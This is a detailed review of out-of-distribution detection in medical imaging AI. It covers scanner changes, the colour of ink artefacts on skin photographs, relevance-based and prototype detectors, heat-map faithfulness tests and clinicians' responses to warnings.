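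*CURE-OOD* (2026) is a benchmark for networks that predict patients' survival from scans. Its unfamiliar images differ from the ordinary ones in acquisition settings such as slice thickness and tube current. Predictions generally got worse when the settings changed, though only modestly for overall survival. But two detectors tended to score the changed scans as more familiar than the ordinary ones. Monte Carlo dropout averaged an AUROC of 47.2%, and ASH, which computes an energy score after simplifying the features, averaged 41.9%.

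Another approach is to count it as a mistake when a detector flags a scan because it comes from a new scanner. *Tumor-anchored deep feature random forests for out-of-distribution detection in lung cancer segmentation* (2025) does this for a detector that accompanies software for outlining lung tumours. In one test, scans from one scanner maker were absent from the detector's training but still counted as in-distribution. The detector wrongly flagged 9.1% of scans from GE machines and 10.2% from Siemens. A version that combined several detectors cut these rates to 1.3% and 2.5%, but its AUROC for images meant to be unfamiliar fell by about two points. This approach makes sense if the software still outlines tumours well on the new machines, but otherwise the lower false-alarm rate means fewer warnings about a real problem.

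Tests on whole-slide pathology images are larger, but the question remains open. *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images* (Kahya, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a detector called ZIO on more than 14,700 slides from five research consortia. ZIO uses a network trained to match slides with written descriptions. For each familiar diagnosis, it averages the network's features for the diagnosis's name with those for one example slide. It flags a new slide as unfamiliar if the slide's features aren't similar to any of these averages. ZIO outperformed 40 other detectors.

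ZIO seems to respond more to disease than to site. With two types of lung cancer as the familiar diagnoses, it detected breast cancer with an AUROC of 95.1% when the slides came from the same consortium as the lung slides, and 95.5% and 95.7% when they came from two other consortia. If site had a large effect on the score, the slides from the other consortia should have been much easier to detect. The weighted Mahalanobis sum behaves in almost the opposite way, since it depends on changes in equipment.

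Every set that Kahya and colleagues tested as unfamiliar differed in disease or stain, not just in where the slides came from. They never tested slides of the same two lung cancers from another consortium. They also don't report diagnostic accuracy by site, so their results can't show whether ZIO would warn a hospital that a lung-cancer classifier was failing on its slides.

Softmax confidence may be more useful on whole slides than on single crops, because software can average it over many small tiles. In *Implementing trust in non-small cell lung cancer diagnosis*, such an average separated familiar slides from those outside the classifier's scope with an AUROC of 96.0%. A score based on the network's uncertainty estimates reached 91.0%. But the network had a special final layer for estimating uncertainty, so a hospital could not add this detector to just any finished classifier.

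### What a clinician or physicist can check

The most useful information for detecting a new scanner may already be in the image file. Medical scans usually carry metadata that records the machine and its settings, and Gutbrod and colleagues used it to find the Siemens Vision scans. A rule that checked each scan's machine against a list of the training scanners would have flagged all of those scans and none from the listed scanners. It would have matched the weighted sum's 100% without using any features, and anyone could understand its warning that the scanner was not in the training set.

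Metadata can miss changes that affect an image. The scanner's name stays the same when a part wears out, and a slide's file may not record that the laboratory has changed its stain. A phone photograph may have no useful metadata at all. Brightness histograms can help in some of these cases. A medical physicist could plot a new scan's histogram over the range for the training scans, see an unusually large number of bright pixels, for example, and then look for a cause, such as a changed setting. For a stained slide, separate histograms for red, green and blue might show a change in the dyes.

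None of these checks shows whether the classifier still works. To find out, a hospital needs many scans from the new machine with confirmed diagnoses. If the true accuracy is 85%, an estimate from 200 scans has a margin of error of about five percentage points either way, which is too wide to reliably detect a fall from 90%. With 1,000 scans, the margin is about two points.

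## Ink on skin photographs: why the colour of an artefact changes detection

Metadata can identify a new scanner but not ink drawn on a patient's skin, so a detector has to find the ink in the image itself. In their 2026 paper, Anthony and colleagues found that red ink, which is close to the colour of a typical skin lesion, was easier to detect than green, purple or black ink.

This is surprising because researchers usually assume that the more an unfamiliar image resembles the training images, the harder it is to detect. The terms near-OOD and far-OOD are based on that assumption.

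Anthony and colleagues call their finding the Invisible Gorilla Effect, after a 1999 psychology experiment. Viewers counted basketball passes between players in white shirts, and about half failed to notice a person in a gorilla suit, as The Transmitter recounts in *Attention not necessary for visual awareness, large study suggests*. Later experiments found that people notice an unexpected object more often when it resembles what they are watching. In the analogy, the lesion corresponds to the players in white shirts and black ink to the gorilla.

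### Forty detectors and two kinds of artefact

The main classifier labelled skin lesions as malignant or benign. Its 25,266 training photographs contained no rulers, ink or colour charts (coloured patches beside the lesion). The researchers then sorted thousands of photographs with ink or charts by the colour of the artefact. They compared each colour with the average lesion colour, which has red, green and blue values of 176, 116 and 77. Black charts average 66, 61 and 60, so their distance from the lesion colour is

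√(110² + 55² + 17²) ≈ 124

For charts, any colour closer than 90 counted as similar. Yellow just qualified at 86, and white just missed at 100.

The paper tests 40 detectors in 3,795 settings on seven benchmarks, which include chest X-rays and factory photographs of pills and metal nuts as well as skin photographs. Thirty of the detectors are post-hoc, of which 17 are feature-based and 13 confidence-based. The table gives the AUROC on skin photographs for four of these thirty and the average for each group. The paper counts ViM as confidence-based, although it also uses features.

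| Detector | Red ink | Green, purple or black ink | Red, orange or yellow charts | Green, blue, black or grey charts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 77.0% | 63.6% | 96.7% | 95.4% |
| Distance to nearest training images | 85.7% | 70.1% | 91.3% | 90.6% |
| Softmax confidence | 69.8% | 68.7% | 57.5% | 55.4% |
| ViM | 75.3% | 74.5% | 65.2% | 64.0% |
| Average, feature-based | 74.6% | 62.5% | 82.2% | 80.1% |
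| Average, confidence-based | 71.6% | 70.6% | 62.2% | 60.2% |

The paper's headline figure is that AUROC with the Mahalanobis distance is 31.5% higher for red ink than for black ink. This is probably a relative increase, which would put black ink at about 59%, 18 points below the 77.0% for red ink.

When the artefact's colour was unlike the lesion, feature-based detectors lost 12.1 points on ink and 2.1 on charts, an average of 7.1. Confidence-based detectors lost an average of 1.5 points across the two artefacts and 2.0 on charts alone, so almost all of the difference between the two families comes from ink.

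Feature-based detectors were still far better at finding charts of any colour, but confidence-based detectors were eight points ahead on green, purple or black ink. Confidence-based detectors also depend on more than colour. Anthony and Kamnitsas showed that some artefacts, such as rulers, happen to raise a classifier's confidence.

### Only 22 photographs with red ink

The collection has 1,481 photographs with only purple ink and 839 with only black, but just 22 with only red and 22 with only green. The paper reports narrow confidence intervals and a very small p-value for the difference between red and green. Both come from training the classifier 25 times and testing it on the same few photographs. They show that retraining the classifier would probably give a similar result, but not that testing it on another 22 photographs would. By a standard approximation, an AUROC of 77% measured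 on 22 unfamiliar images has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points.

The charts are a better test because there are hundreds of photographs for most colours. On these, the Mahalanobis distance lost only 1.3 points with ResNet18 and 0.3 points with each of two other networks. The researchers left out charts covering 10% or more of the image because detectors found those almost perfectly, whatever their colour.

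The metal-nut test adds little evidence because it has only eight photographs for each of two inks, and the inks are about equally far from the colour of the nuts. Their distances are 41 and 45, on either side of the cutoff of 42 between similar and dissimilar, and the paper is inconsistent about which ink is the similar one.

No independent replication or published reply seems to have appeared since the paper came out in February 2026. The most useful next test would use a larger set of photographs with red ink.

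### Changing the colour and nothing else

Photographs with red in them may also differ from the others in the type of lesion they show. *ICON decomposition* (2026) found that, in a similar skin collection, a red colour artefact tends to occur with benign moles and rulers tend to occur with melanoma. The correlations are weak, at 0.22 and 0.18 respectively, but a detector that seems to respond to colour could still be responding to the type of lesion.

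To rule this out, Anthony and colleagues made copies of the chart photographs in which they changed only the chart's colour, keeping its shading and texture. They turned red, orange and yellow charts black, and gave the other charts the average lesion colour.

Turning the charts black worsened detection for 16 of the 17 feature-based detectors. For the Mahalanobis distance, the AUROC fell from 96.7% to 93.8%. Giving the other charts the lesion colour improved detection for 12 of the 17, and raised the AUROC for the Mahalanobis distance from 95.4% to 96.1%. Colour alone therefore affects detection, though only slightly for the Mahalanobis distance.

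All 30 post-hoc detectors did better on the lesion-coloured copies than on the black ones, by an average of 3.7 points for feature-based detectors and 4.2 for confidence-based ones. These results don't support the idea that feature-based detectors are especially sensitive to colour. However, the researchers made no recoloured copies of the ink photographs, where the large difference between the two types of detector appeared.

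In a second control, Anthony and colleagues used classifiers for enlarged hearts, which appear as bright areas on chest X-rays. They pasted small squares onto the X-rays, each covering 1% of the image, and tested how well the Mahalanobis distance detected them. The AUROC fell by an average of 6.31% as the squares went from bright to dark. When they cut the brightness of the heart to a third in every training image and trained new classifiers, the trend reversed, and the AUROC fell by 4.28% as the squares went from dark to bright.

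This is the most convincing evidence in the paper, because the squares were the same in both tests and the result reversed. It doesn't quite prove that the classifier's focus on the heart is the cause. Darkening every heart also changes which brightness levels are common in the training images, and that alone might change a dark square's score. Darkening an equally large area unrelated to the diagnosis would separate the two explanations.

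Other results in the paper give some support to the second explanation. Deep SVDD and Foreign Patch Interpolation don't use the classifier, so the features it relies on can't affect them. They still showed similar drops for colours unlike the lesion, so at least part of the effect may come from the colours in the training images.

### How a distance score can discount colour

For feature-based detectors, Anthony and colleagues propose a more specific cause:

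1. The features of ordinary training photographs vary widely in some directions, and those directions tend to be sensitive to colour. This is plausible for skin, since lesions range from pink to nearly black.
2. Ink of an unfamiliar colour shifts an image's features largely along the same directions.
3. The Mahalanobis distance discounts highly variable directions, as in the earlier two-feature example, so even a large shift adds little to the score.

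To test this, they found the main directions of variation in the training features and calculated how well an image's position along each one separated lesion-coloured artefacts from the others. They then compared this colour sensitivity with the variance of the training images in the same direction. The rank correlation was 0.47, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the two rankings match exactly. This supports the explanation but leaves much of the pattern unaccounted for.

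It is often right to discount the directions in which familiar images vary widely. Di Salvo and colleagues compared familiar tissue images with cell samples from another source, using the part of the features that a small autoencoder failed to reproduce. Relative to the familiar images, the unfamiliar ones deviated 1.64 times as much in the directions where familiar images barely vary as in the highly variable directions. A detector that gave every direction equal weight might therefore find more black ink but miss more changes of other kinds.

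The proposed cause explains why black ink adds little to the distance, but not why red ink adds more. Filters that respond to lesions may also respond strongly to a lesion-coloured mark with the wrong shape, though the paper doesn't test this. The proposed cause also can't explain why softmax confidence did worse on the black charts, because softmax confidence doesn't discount directions that vary a lot.

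### Varying the colours in training

One possible remedy is to randomly change the brightness, contrast and saturation of the training photographs so that the classifier relies less on exact colours. Anthony and colleagues tried a light and a heavy version of this.

They judge the results inconsistent, because the gap between red and other inks shrank for some detectors and grew or reversed for others. With the light version, the softmax confidence detector's score fell from 69.8% to 63.5% on red ink and rose from 68.7% to 71.8% on the other inks. The score of ASH, the energy-based detector, fell from 73.0% to 43.5% on the other inks, worse than guessing. The heavy version also lowered the classifier's accuracy on familiar photographs by 5.5 points.

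A hospital may care more about how much ink the detector finds than about the gap between red ink and other colours. With the Mahalanobis distance, the light version raised AUROC from 77.0% to 85.6% on red ink and from 63.6% to 70.9% on the other colours, though the gap stayed about as wide. The classifier's accuracy fell by only 0.1 points. The method requires retraining the classifier, so it can't be used on a finished product.

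### Removing the colour-sensitive directions

The second remedy leaves the classifier alone and changes the features before the detector uses them. The researchers took the five directions that were most sensitive to an artefact's colour and removed them:

z′ = z − UUᵀz

Here z is the image's list of features, and the columns of U are the five directions. The subtraction removes the part of z that lies along those directions, and the detector then measures the distance as usual. This added about two milliseconds per image. Only one of the 40 detectors, a diffusion model, showed no drop in any of the three skin tests, and it took almost five seconds.

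Removing the five directions raised the Mahalanobis distance's score from 63.6% to 75.8% on green, purple and black ink, and left it about the same on red ink. FeatureNorm, which measures the overall size of the features, rose from 52.9% to 74.5% on the harder inks. But XOOD-M, another feature-based detector, got worse on both inks and charts. On red, orange and yellow charts, it fell from 88.5% to 61.2%.

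The number five also matters a great deal. The table gives the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance on ink.

| Directions removed | Red ink | Green, purple or black ink |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.0% | 63.6% |
| 2 | 77.2% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 77.5% | 75.8% |
| 10 | 53.7% | 59.4% |
| 20 | 48.2% | 47.0% |

Removing ten directions instead of five would make the detector worse than the original. Five is an oracle choice, like the best layer for pacemakers. The researchers also needed artefacts already sorted by colour to find the directions, but they found them on charts and tested them on ink, so the directions carry over from one kind of artefact to another. A hospital could perhaps make its own examples by pasting coloured patches onto ordinary photographs, but it would still have to guess how many directions to remove.

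The proposed cause does not easily explain the size of the improvement. If the distance merely gives these directions little weight, they have little influence on which images the detector flags, and removing five of them should make little difference. A gain of 12 points suggests that they were making detection worse. Inked photographs may lie closer to the average along these directions than ordinary photographs do, or a few ordinary photographs may lie so far from the average that the detector scores them as more unusual than the inked ones.

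### What a missing flag means

The classifier was also less accurate on photographs with some of the ink that was hard to detect. Its accuracy was about 20 percentage points lower with purple ink than on familiar photographs, and 9 points lower with black ink. In a conference talk on the paper, the researchers reported overall accuracy of 90.8% on familiar photographs and 74.3% on unfamiliar ones. As with the annotated ultrasounds, the marked cases may be harder to diagnose, so the ink may not have caused all of the drop.

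Black ink is obvious to a dermatologist, but the absence of a warning is little evidence that the software has allowed for it. Even when the threshold was strict enough to reject a fifth of familiar photographs, the Mahalanobis distance missed 54% of the photographs with red ink and 64% of those with other inks.

Suppose 100 of a clinic's 1,000 photographs have black or purple ink. At that threshold, the detector would pass about 720 of the 900 clean photographs and 64 of the inked ones. Of the photographs without a flag, 8% would have ink, compared with 10% of all photographs, so a missing flag is almost no evidence that a photograph is free of ink. The detector let through only about 1.4% of photographs with small green, blue, black or grey charts, so a missing flag would be good evidence that no such chart was there, although the screen looks the same in both cases.

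Doctors can't always make up for what a detector misses, because they overlook things too. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, cites an experiment in which 83% of radiologists searching a chest CT for lung nodules failed to report a gorilla the size of a matchbook. Shin also reviews evidence that people check less carefully when they trust an automated system. If radiologists search less thoroughly when a detector flags nothing, a weak detector could be worse for patients than no detector.

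Ink on skin is an easier case because the dermatologist can see it in the photograph. If there is ink near the lesion, the safest course is to treat the image as unfamiliar whether or not the software flags it. The software could also list the artefacts its developers tested and the share it missed for each colour. A dermatologist who read "misses 64% of photographs with black, purple or green ink" would know not to be reassured when no warning appears.

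## Explaining a flag: neuron relevance and similar training images

An endoscopist may see nothing obviously odd in a flagged image of the bowel. Software can explain the flag with a heat map of what the network responded to, or with similar training images for comparison. Chhetri and colleagues designed NERO, their 2025 detector for endoscopy, to provide heat maps.

### Sharing an output back among the neurons

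NERO uses layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides a network's output among the neurons that produced it. It applies this only to the classifier's last step, where each logit is a weighted sum of the features plus a fixed number called the bias. A neuron's share of a label is its part of that sum divided by the whole logit. Its relevance adds up these shares over all the labels, each multiplied by the classifier's output for that label:

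rⱼ = Σ (aⱼwⱼₖ / zₖ) · yₖ

Here aⱼ is the value of feature j, wⱼₖ is its weight for label k, zₖ is the logit and yₖ is the output.

Suppose a classifier with three neurons labels images as either the pylorus or the Z-line, where the gullet meets the stomach. For one image, the logits are 8 and 5, so the probabilities are about 0.95 and 0.05.

| | Part of pylorus logit | Share | Part of Z-line logit | Share | Relevance |
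|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 6 | 75% | 2 | 40% | 0.73 |
| Neuron 2 | 1 | 12.5% | 2 | 40% | 0.14 |
| Neuron 3 | −1 | −12.5% | 1 | 20% | −0.11 |
| Bias | 2 | 25% | 0 | 0% | 0.24 |
| Total | 8 | 100% | 5 | 100% | 1.00 |

Neuron 1 has a relevance of 0.75 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.05, or about 0.73. Neuron 3 has negative relevance because it lowers the pylorus logit.

The example divides up probabilities, but Chhetri and colleagues don't say whether they used probabilities or logits. The choice matters most for the bias. With logits, zₖ and yₖ would cancel, so the bias would have a relevance of 2 for every image. They found that the bias's relevance helped separate familiar from unfamiliar images, so they presumably used probabilities.

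In that case, the bias relevance mostly reflects how small the top logit is. If all three features were half as strong, the pylorus logit would fall to 5 and the bias share would rise from 25% to 40%. This part of NERO therefore resembles the detector that uses only the largest logit, and it may fail in the same way when an unfamiliar object produces a large logit.

### From relevance to a score

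NERO turns the relevances into a score as follows:

1. Compute the relevance of every neuron for each training image, keep the main directions in which these patterns vary, and average them within each class.
2. For a new image, measure the straight-line distance D from its pattern to the nearest class average.
3. Add the size of the bias relevance, multiplied by a constant λ that makes the two parts equal on average over the training images.
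4. Multiply the result by F, the total activity of the neurons with the least relevance.

score = (D + λ|r_bias|) × F

The last step assumes that neurons with little influence on the prediction may still respond to unfamiliar content. The Residual score relies on a similar idea.

Chhetri and colleagues tested NERO on two public endoscopy collections. Kvasir-v2 has 1,000 images in each of eight classes. They trained the classifier on three healthy landmarks (the pylorus, the Z-line and the cecum, where the large bowel begins) and used the other five classes, including polyps and ulcerative colitis, as unfamiliar images. GastroVision has 27 classes of very uneven size, and they treated 11 of them as familiar.

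Each cell in the table gives the AUROC followed by the FPR95. DeiT is a transformer, a type of network that processes an image as a grid of patches. NECO is a feature-based detector that measures how much of an image's feature vector lies along the main directions of the training images' features.

| Detector | Kvasir-v2, ResNet18 | Kvasir-v2, DeiT | GastroVision, ResNet18 | GastroVision, DeiT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
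| Softmax confidence | 90.3% / 41.7% | 87.1% / 40.2% | 66.9% / 90.6% | 70.0% / 90.7% |
| ODIN | 91.8% / 35.4% | 88.4% / 36.4% | 69.8% / 79.3% | 73.4% / 83.7% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 84.1% / 54.1% | 94.5% / 21.9% | 65.9% / 89.7% | 75.7% / 81.4% |
| ViM | 90.6% / 41.1% | 93.9% / 24.4% | 72.7% / 77.0% | 76.7% / 78.4% |
| NECO | 89.6% / 47.9% | 88.3% / 37.6% | 79.8% / 71.6% | 77.0% / 81.9% |
| NERO | 90.8% / 28.8% | 92.7% / 19.0% | 76.0% / 74.3% | 82.0% / 76.7% |

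On Kvasir-v2 with ResNet18, NERO's AUROC is only half a point higher than that of softmax confidence, but NERO misses far fewer unfamiliar images at the usual threshold. Out of 5,000 such images, the FPR95 figures correspond to 1,442 misses for NERO and 2,086 for softmax confidence.

In three of the four settings, at least one other method had a higher AUROC than NERO: ODIN on Kvasir-v2 with ResNet18, the Mahalanobis distance and ViM on Kvasir-v2 with DeiT, and NECO on GastroVision with ResNet18. NERO had the best results on both measures only on GastroVision with DeiT, where it still missed 77% of unfamiliar images.

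These are also best-case figures. Chhetri and colleagues told the paper's peer reviewers that they had reported results for the best number of low-relevance neurons, though performance was similar over a wide range. When one reviewer asked for results without the bias term, they replied that the term consistently helped, but the paper gives no figures for this.

NERO did worse when Chhetri and colleagues ran it with other transformers in their 2026 paper on named components. It reached 76.6% on the same Kvasir-v2 split, compared with 84.1% for the Mahalanobis distance. It also trailed that method on retinal scans, by 76.8% to 90.2%, and on tissue slides, by 74.4% to 93.5%, where it came last of 13 detectors. Three of NERO's four authors also worked on the later paper, so the drop is hard to attribute to mistakes by a team unfamiliar with the method.

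### What NERO's heat maps leave out

The case for NERO therefore depends partly on its explanations. For each familiar class, Chhetri and colleagues take the four neurons with the highest relevance and trace each one's relevance back to the pixels. They compare a familiar image of a pylorus with an unfamiliar one of a polyp, and a familiar image of a Z-line with an unfamiliar one of ulcerative colitis. In both pairs, the relevance maps are strong and concentrated around the landmark in the familiar image, but weaker and more spread out in the unfamiliar one.

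Two chosen pairs are weak evidence, so the researchers also plotted the average relevance of every neuron for each pair of classes. They sorted the neurons by relevance for the familiar class, so its curve slopes smoothly. The unfamiliar class has a different curve, but another familiar class probably would too, because its most relevant neurons are different. A more useful plot would include the other healthy landmarks, and one reviewer asked for all the classes.

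The heat maps also show only a small part of what determines the score. They cover the four most relevant neurons and omit the bias. The distance D uses the pattern across all the neurons, and the factor F comes from the least relevant ones, roughly half of the total. NERO could therefore flag an image whose four maps look normal.

The maps show where the network found signs of a pylorus, not where the polyp is. A weak, scattered map means roughly that little in the image resembles a pylorus, but an endoscopist would need a normal map beside it to recognise that it was weak. Chhetri and colleagues did not test whether clinicians could use the maps.

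### Testing a heat map by removing pixels

A heat map is faithful if it marks the pixels that influenced the classifier's output. The usual test removes the marked areas first and measures how quickly the output changes. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) applied this test to a breast MRI classifier and found that the test's result depends on how the pixels are removed.

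When the researchers replaced patches of the scan with black, average confidence over the whole removal process was 0.355 for patches chosen at random and between 0.346 and 0.358 for patches chosen using six kinds of heat map, so the maps did hardly better than chance on this test. When they made the network ignore the patches instead, average confidence was 0.512 for random patches and clearly lower, at 0.336, for the two best maps. The researchers attribute the first result to the black patches, which make the scan unlike anything in the training set.

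That problem should be worse for an OOD flag. A black patch is itself an artefact, so the OOD score might rise wherever the patch was placed. A better test would fill the marked area with nearby tissue, much as Anthony and Kamnitsas removed rulers from skin photographs, and then check whether the score falls below the threshold. The NERO paper does not include such a test.

A saliency map can show what a classifier relied on and still miss the disease. Jaheen (2026), in *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?*, tested three kinds of map on 1,345 mammogram views containing cancer. In 94% to 99% of views, removing the most highlighted pixels lowered the cancer score more than removing the least highlighted ones. But for Grad-CAM, a widely used method, the brightest point fell on or within 5 mm of the cancer in only 58% of views of less dense breasts and 44% of views of dense ones. The classifiers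 also relied less on the cancer in dense breasts, so some of the maps that missed it may have correctly shown what the classifier used.

### When the evidence is scattered or missing

Heat maps work best for compact features. In Jaheen's study, solid masses stood out from the rest of the breast about 3.5 times as much as calcifications (clusters of tiny specks). This explains much of the gap between dense and less dense breasts, because cancers in dense breasts were more often calcifications. A new scanner is a more extreme case because it can change every pixel slightly. A map that highlighted the whole image might be correct, but it would give a doctor nothing in particular to check.

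Missing evidence is harder still to show. If a detector flags a picture labelled "pylorus" because the opening of the stomach isn't visible, there are no pixels to highlight. *What is Missing?* (2026) explains that when the absence of something is evidence for a label, images with that label usually don't contain it, so ordinary heat maps of those images can't show most of this evidence. Poolpol and colleagues saw a related difficulty in scans without a lesion, where the maps varied more between methods because there was no single target.

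The named components in the 2026 paper by Chhetri and colleagues offer a way to avoid this problem. Software could list the components that usually accompany a label and mark the weak ones, for example "pylorus opening: not found". The blinded expert's descriptions suggest that this could work, since the expert confirmed that the feature was missing from the unfamiliar examples. However, the researchers had chosen those examples because the component was nearly inactive in them, so the result doesn't show that every flagged image is missing a feature.

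The component display would also simplify the score, because the detector combines the 20 strongest components for the predicted class into a single direction. One missing component may therefore have contributed little. The method needs plenty of data to learn clear components. On Kvasir-v2, with 2,400 training images, its results changed noticeably with the number of components and the size of the shift in the features.

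### Showing the nearest training images

Explaining a flag by showing similar training images avoids having to decide where in the image to point. The simplest version uses the nearest-neighbour distance, which Stoica, Leofante and Lomuscio (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Counterfactual Distance*, describe as the distance in feature space from an image to its kth nearest training image. Suppose k is 3 and the closest training images are 0.4, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.1 away. The score is 0.9, and the software can display the third image, which set the score, along with the two closer ones. Deleting the third image from the training set would raise the score to 1.1, so the display does show what determined the score.

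A larger k weakens this link. With k set to 50, the score depends on the fiftieth-nearest image, but a doctor would probably see only the first few. Three frames from one unusual patient could look like close matches even if the other 47 neighbours were far away.

Stoica and colleagues use neighbours in a less direct way. They start from counterfactuals, which are the smallest changes that would make the classifier choose another label. In the simplest version, the counterfactual for each label is the nearest training image that the classifier gives that label. The score is

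s(x) = average distance to the counterfactuals / distance to the average training image

with every distance measured in feature space. A low value means the image is unfamiliar, on the theory that unfamiliar images tend to lie near the boundaries between labels. For a network trained on ten kinds of animal and vehicle, the average score was 0.32 for familiar photographs and 0.19 for house numbers. On a harder set of everyday photographs with 100 labels, the method reached an average AUROC of 97.1%, compared with 82.9% for the nearest-neighbour distance.

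The paper's example of an explanation uses a network trained on the handwritten digits 0 to 5. When given an 8, the network labelled it "3". The display shows the closest 3s and, below them, the closest examples of other digits. The 8 was closer to a 2 than to any 3. A person who sees that neither matches well can conclude that the digit is new to the network.

The 3s in this display did not affect the score, which uses only neighbours with other labels. The researchers added the 3s to illustrate the classifier's prediction. The score also depends on the distance to the average training image, which the display leaves out. A more refined version of the method builds each counterfactual by mixing features from the flagged image and its neighbour, so the result may not correspond to any real image.

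A doctor could also misread a close match, because the displays for the two distances could look almost the same on screen. An image with a close match counts as more familiar under the nearest-neighbour distance, but as less familiar under the counterfactual distance if the match comes from another class.

Stoica and colleagues acknowledge that they have only case studies and no user tests. They also used no medical images. Digits are an easy subject for this kind of explanation because anyone can tell an 8 from a 3, whereas judging whether two X-rays match takes training.

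### Prototypes made from recent patients

A detector can replace thousands of training images with a few prototypes, reference points that each stand for a group of images. *PROTON* (Das, Wasalathilaka and colleagues, 2026) uses prototypes with vision-language models, which are networks trained to match images with text. Such a model can classify a retinal photograph by comparing it with the words "normal" and "diabetic retinopathy", without any training for that task. Turning the similarities into probabilities gives a version of softmax confidence.

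PROTON has no access to the training images, so it builds its prototypes from the images it receives. If the model is at least 70% confident in a label, PROTON stores the image's features under that label, keeping the latest 100. Each label's prototype is the average of its stored features. The score for a new image combines the model's confidence with the distance to the nearest prototype, and the distance gets more weight when confidence varies widely across recent images.

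The table gives the AUROC for retinal photographs.

| Unfamiliar images | Confidence alone | PROTON |
|---|---|---|
| Glaucoma and macular degeneration | 53.9% | 62.7% |
| Ultra-wide-field photographs | 42.4% | 66.3% |
| Everyday photographs | 76.4% | 84.5% |

For the ultra-wide-field photographs, which come from a different type of camera, a nearest-neighbour detector with labelled familiar images reached 70.8% and the Mahalanobis distance reached 68.6%. PROTON comes close without any labels. But detection using confidence alone rose to 87.7% with detailed descriptions of each label, written with help from experts and ChatGPT, so better text may help more than prototypes.

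PROTON's prototypes are hard to use as explanations. Like other class averages, they are not pictures, although software could display the stored image closest to each one. They also change as new patients arrive, so the same photograph could be flagged one day and not another. Unfamiliar images can become part of the prototypes too, because PROTON stores whatever the model is confident about, and the model is often confident about ultra-wide-field photographs. When only 10% of incoming images were familiar, instead of the usual 70%, the AUROC for ultra-wide-field photographs fell from 66.3% to 50.9%.

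The two parts of the score may be more useful to a clinician than the prototypes, because they could support separate warnings about unfamiliarity and low confidence, as with the skin photographs. Das and colleagues used the two parts to sort images into changed appearance, new disease and wrong type of image. They reached a macro-F1 of 0.70, which is well above chance but still leaves many images in the wrong group.

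Few medical prototype studies address unfamiliar images. *Deep Prototype Learning* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, analyses 101 core studies in detail. Only four explicitly detect or reject unknown inputs, and only one of those explains its answers by showing matching parts of images. The survey excludes nearest-neighbour methods added to an already trained network, so it understates how much work exists on explanation by example.

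Tests of the explanations are just as rare. Of the 26 core studies that display image parts or whole cases, four check whether the display is faithful. A common problem is that a network's response to a small patch can depend on pixels well outside it, so the box on the screen may not contain what produced the match. Le and colleagues recommend removing the marked region to see whether the match weakens, and removing the prototype to see whether the prediction changes. No study they reviewed did both. They found only one reader study with clinicians, in which adding explanations to the predictions did not significantly improve accuracy.

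### Do the neighbours look similar to a radiologist?

Displaying the exact images that set the score is useful only if doctors can see the resemblance. *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026) tested this for chest X-rays. In each of 300 trials, a radiologist saw a reference X-ray and chose which of two others was clinically more similar. The researchers checked which of the two was closer to the reference in the feature spaces of 18 publicly available networks.

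The networks' choices matched the radiologist's 42.7% to 51.3% of the time, and none did significantly better than guessing. Differences of opinion about similarity can't fully explain this, because a second radiologist made the same choice as the first in 73 of 100 trials. The networks did no better on the 77 trials in which exactly one candidate shared a finding with the reference X-ray.

The trials did not specifically use near neighbours, and in a large training set the closest few images might resemble the flagged one much more than either candidate did. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that a short distance means a clinical resemblance. Networks can also place images close together because they came from the same scanner, a similarity that a radiologist would rightly ignore when judging disease.

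If the nearest training X-rays look nothing like the patient's, the patient's image may be unfamiliar to the network, or the network may group X-rays differently from a radiologist. Showing the nearest training images for unflagged X-rays as well would let doctors learn how close a match normally looks. The supplier would need permission to show other patients' images at every hospital that uses the software.

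## What doctors did when shown warnings

A flag helps a patient only if it changes what a doctor does, and very few studies have measured whether it does. A search found no reader studies from 2025 or 2026 that showed doctors flags from a working OOD detector. The closest evidence is a small 2022 study that used mock warnings. Other experiments tested related displays, such as confidence figures, uncertainty maps and example images.

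Some doctors want such warnings. In *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, one radiologist complained that "the software will never say that it doesn't know."

### Eight doctors and a mock warning

In *Exploring How Anomalous Model Input and Output Alerts Affect Decision-Making in Healthcare* (2022), Radensky, Burson and colleagues watched four radiologists and four other physicians read 26 chest X-rays for pneumonia. Each X-ray came with a classifier's answer and its confidence, plus a saliency map if the answer was pneumonia. Some also came with a warning that the confidence was very high or very low, that the saliency map focused outside the lungs, or that the image was unlike the training data.

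The researchers added the unusual-image warning by hand instead of using a detector. They chose X-rays that had large black borders and looked like children's, and put the warning on some of them. They also presented one of the classifier's correct answers as wrong, because they needed more examples of it failing on such images.

All four non-radiologists wanted this warning in future, and three thought it had improved how they used the software. Only one radiologist wanted it. Radensky and colleagues suggest that non-radiologists rely on the software more, so they benefit more from knowing when it is unreliable. Radiologists may also need the warning less because they can recognise a child's chest at a glance. They might find a warning about a subtle change in a scanner more useful, but the study didn't include images affected by such a change.

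Four of the eight doctors said they disregarded the classifier's answer when they saw the warning. One called the warning "more of a nuisance than anything", and another felt the confidence figure was enough. Relying on that figure alone is risky because classifiers can assign very high confidence to their answers on unfamiliar images.

A longer version of the warning added two typical training X-rays, one with pneumonia and one without. None of the doctors described them as useful, though three thought such examples might help with rare diseases or junior staff. Their reaction is only weak evidence against showing the nearest training images. Typical images don't show how close the flagged X-ray is to anything in the training set, and these doctors already knew what an adult chest looks like.

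The wording of the saliency-map warning also misled one doctor, who thought it implied that the software had reached "some brilliant conclusion", the opposite of what the researchers intended.

### Thirty-three radiologists, but no unusual-image warning

Radensky and colleagues then ran a larger experiment with 33 radiologists. They tested only the warnings about high and low confidence, which radiologists had liked best, because the others seemed to need a lot of redesign. The experiment therefore provides no direct evidence about OOD warnings.

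Each radiologist read nine X-rays with the warnings switched on and nine with them off. They rated each X-ray for suspected pneumonia on a seven-point scale, saw the classifier's answer, and then rated it again. The warnings made no significant difference to how far the second rating moved towards the correct answer, whether the classifier was right or wrong. The radiologists didn't clearly prefer the version with warnings.

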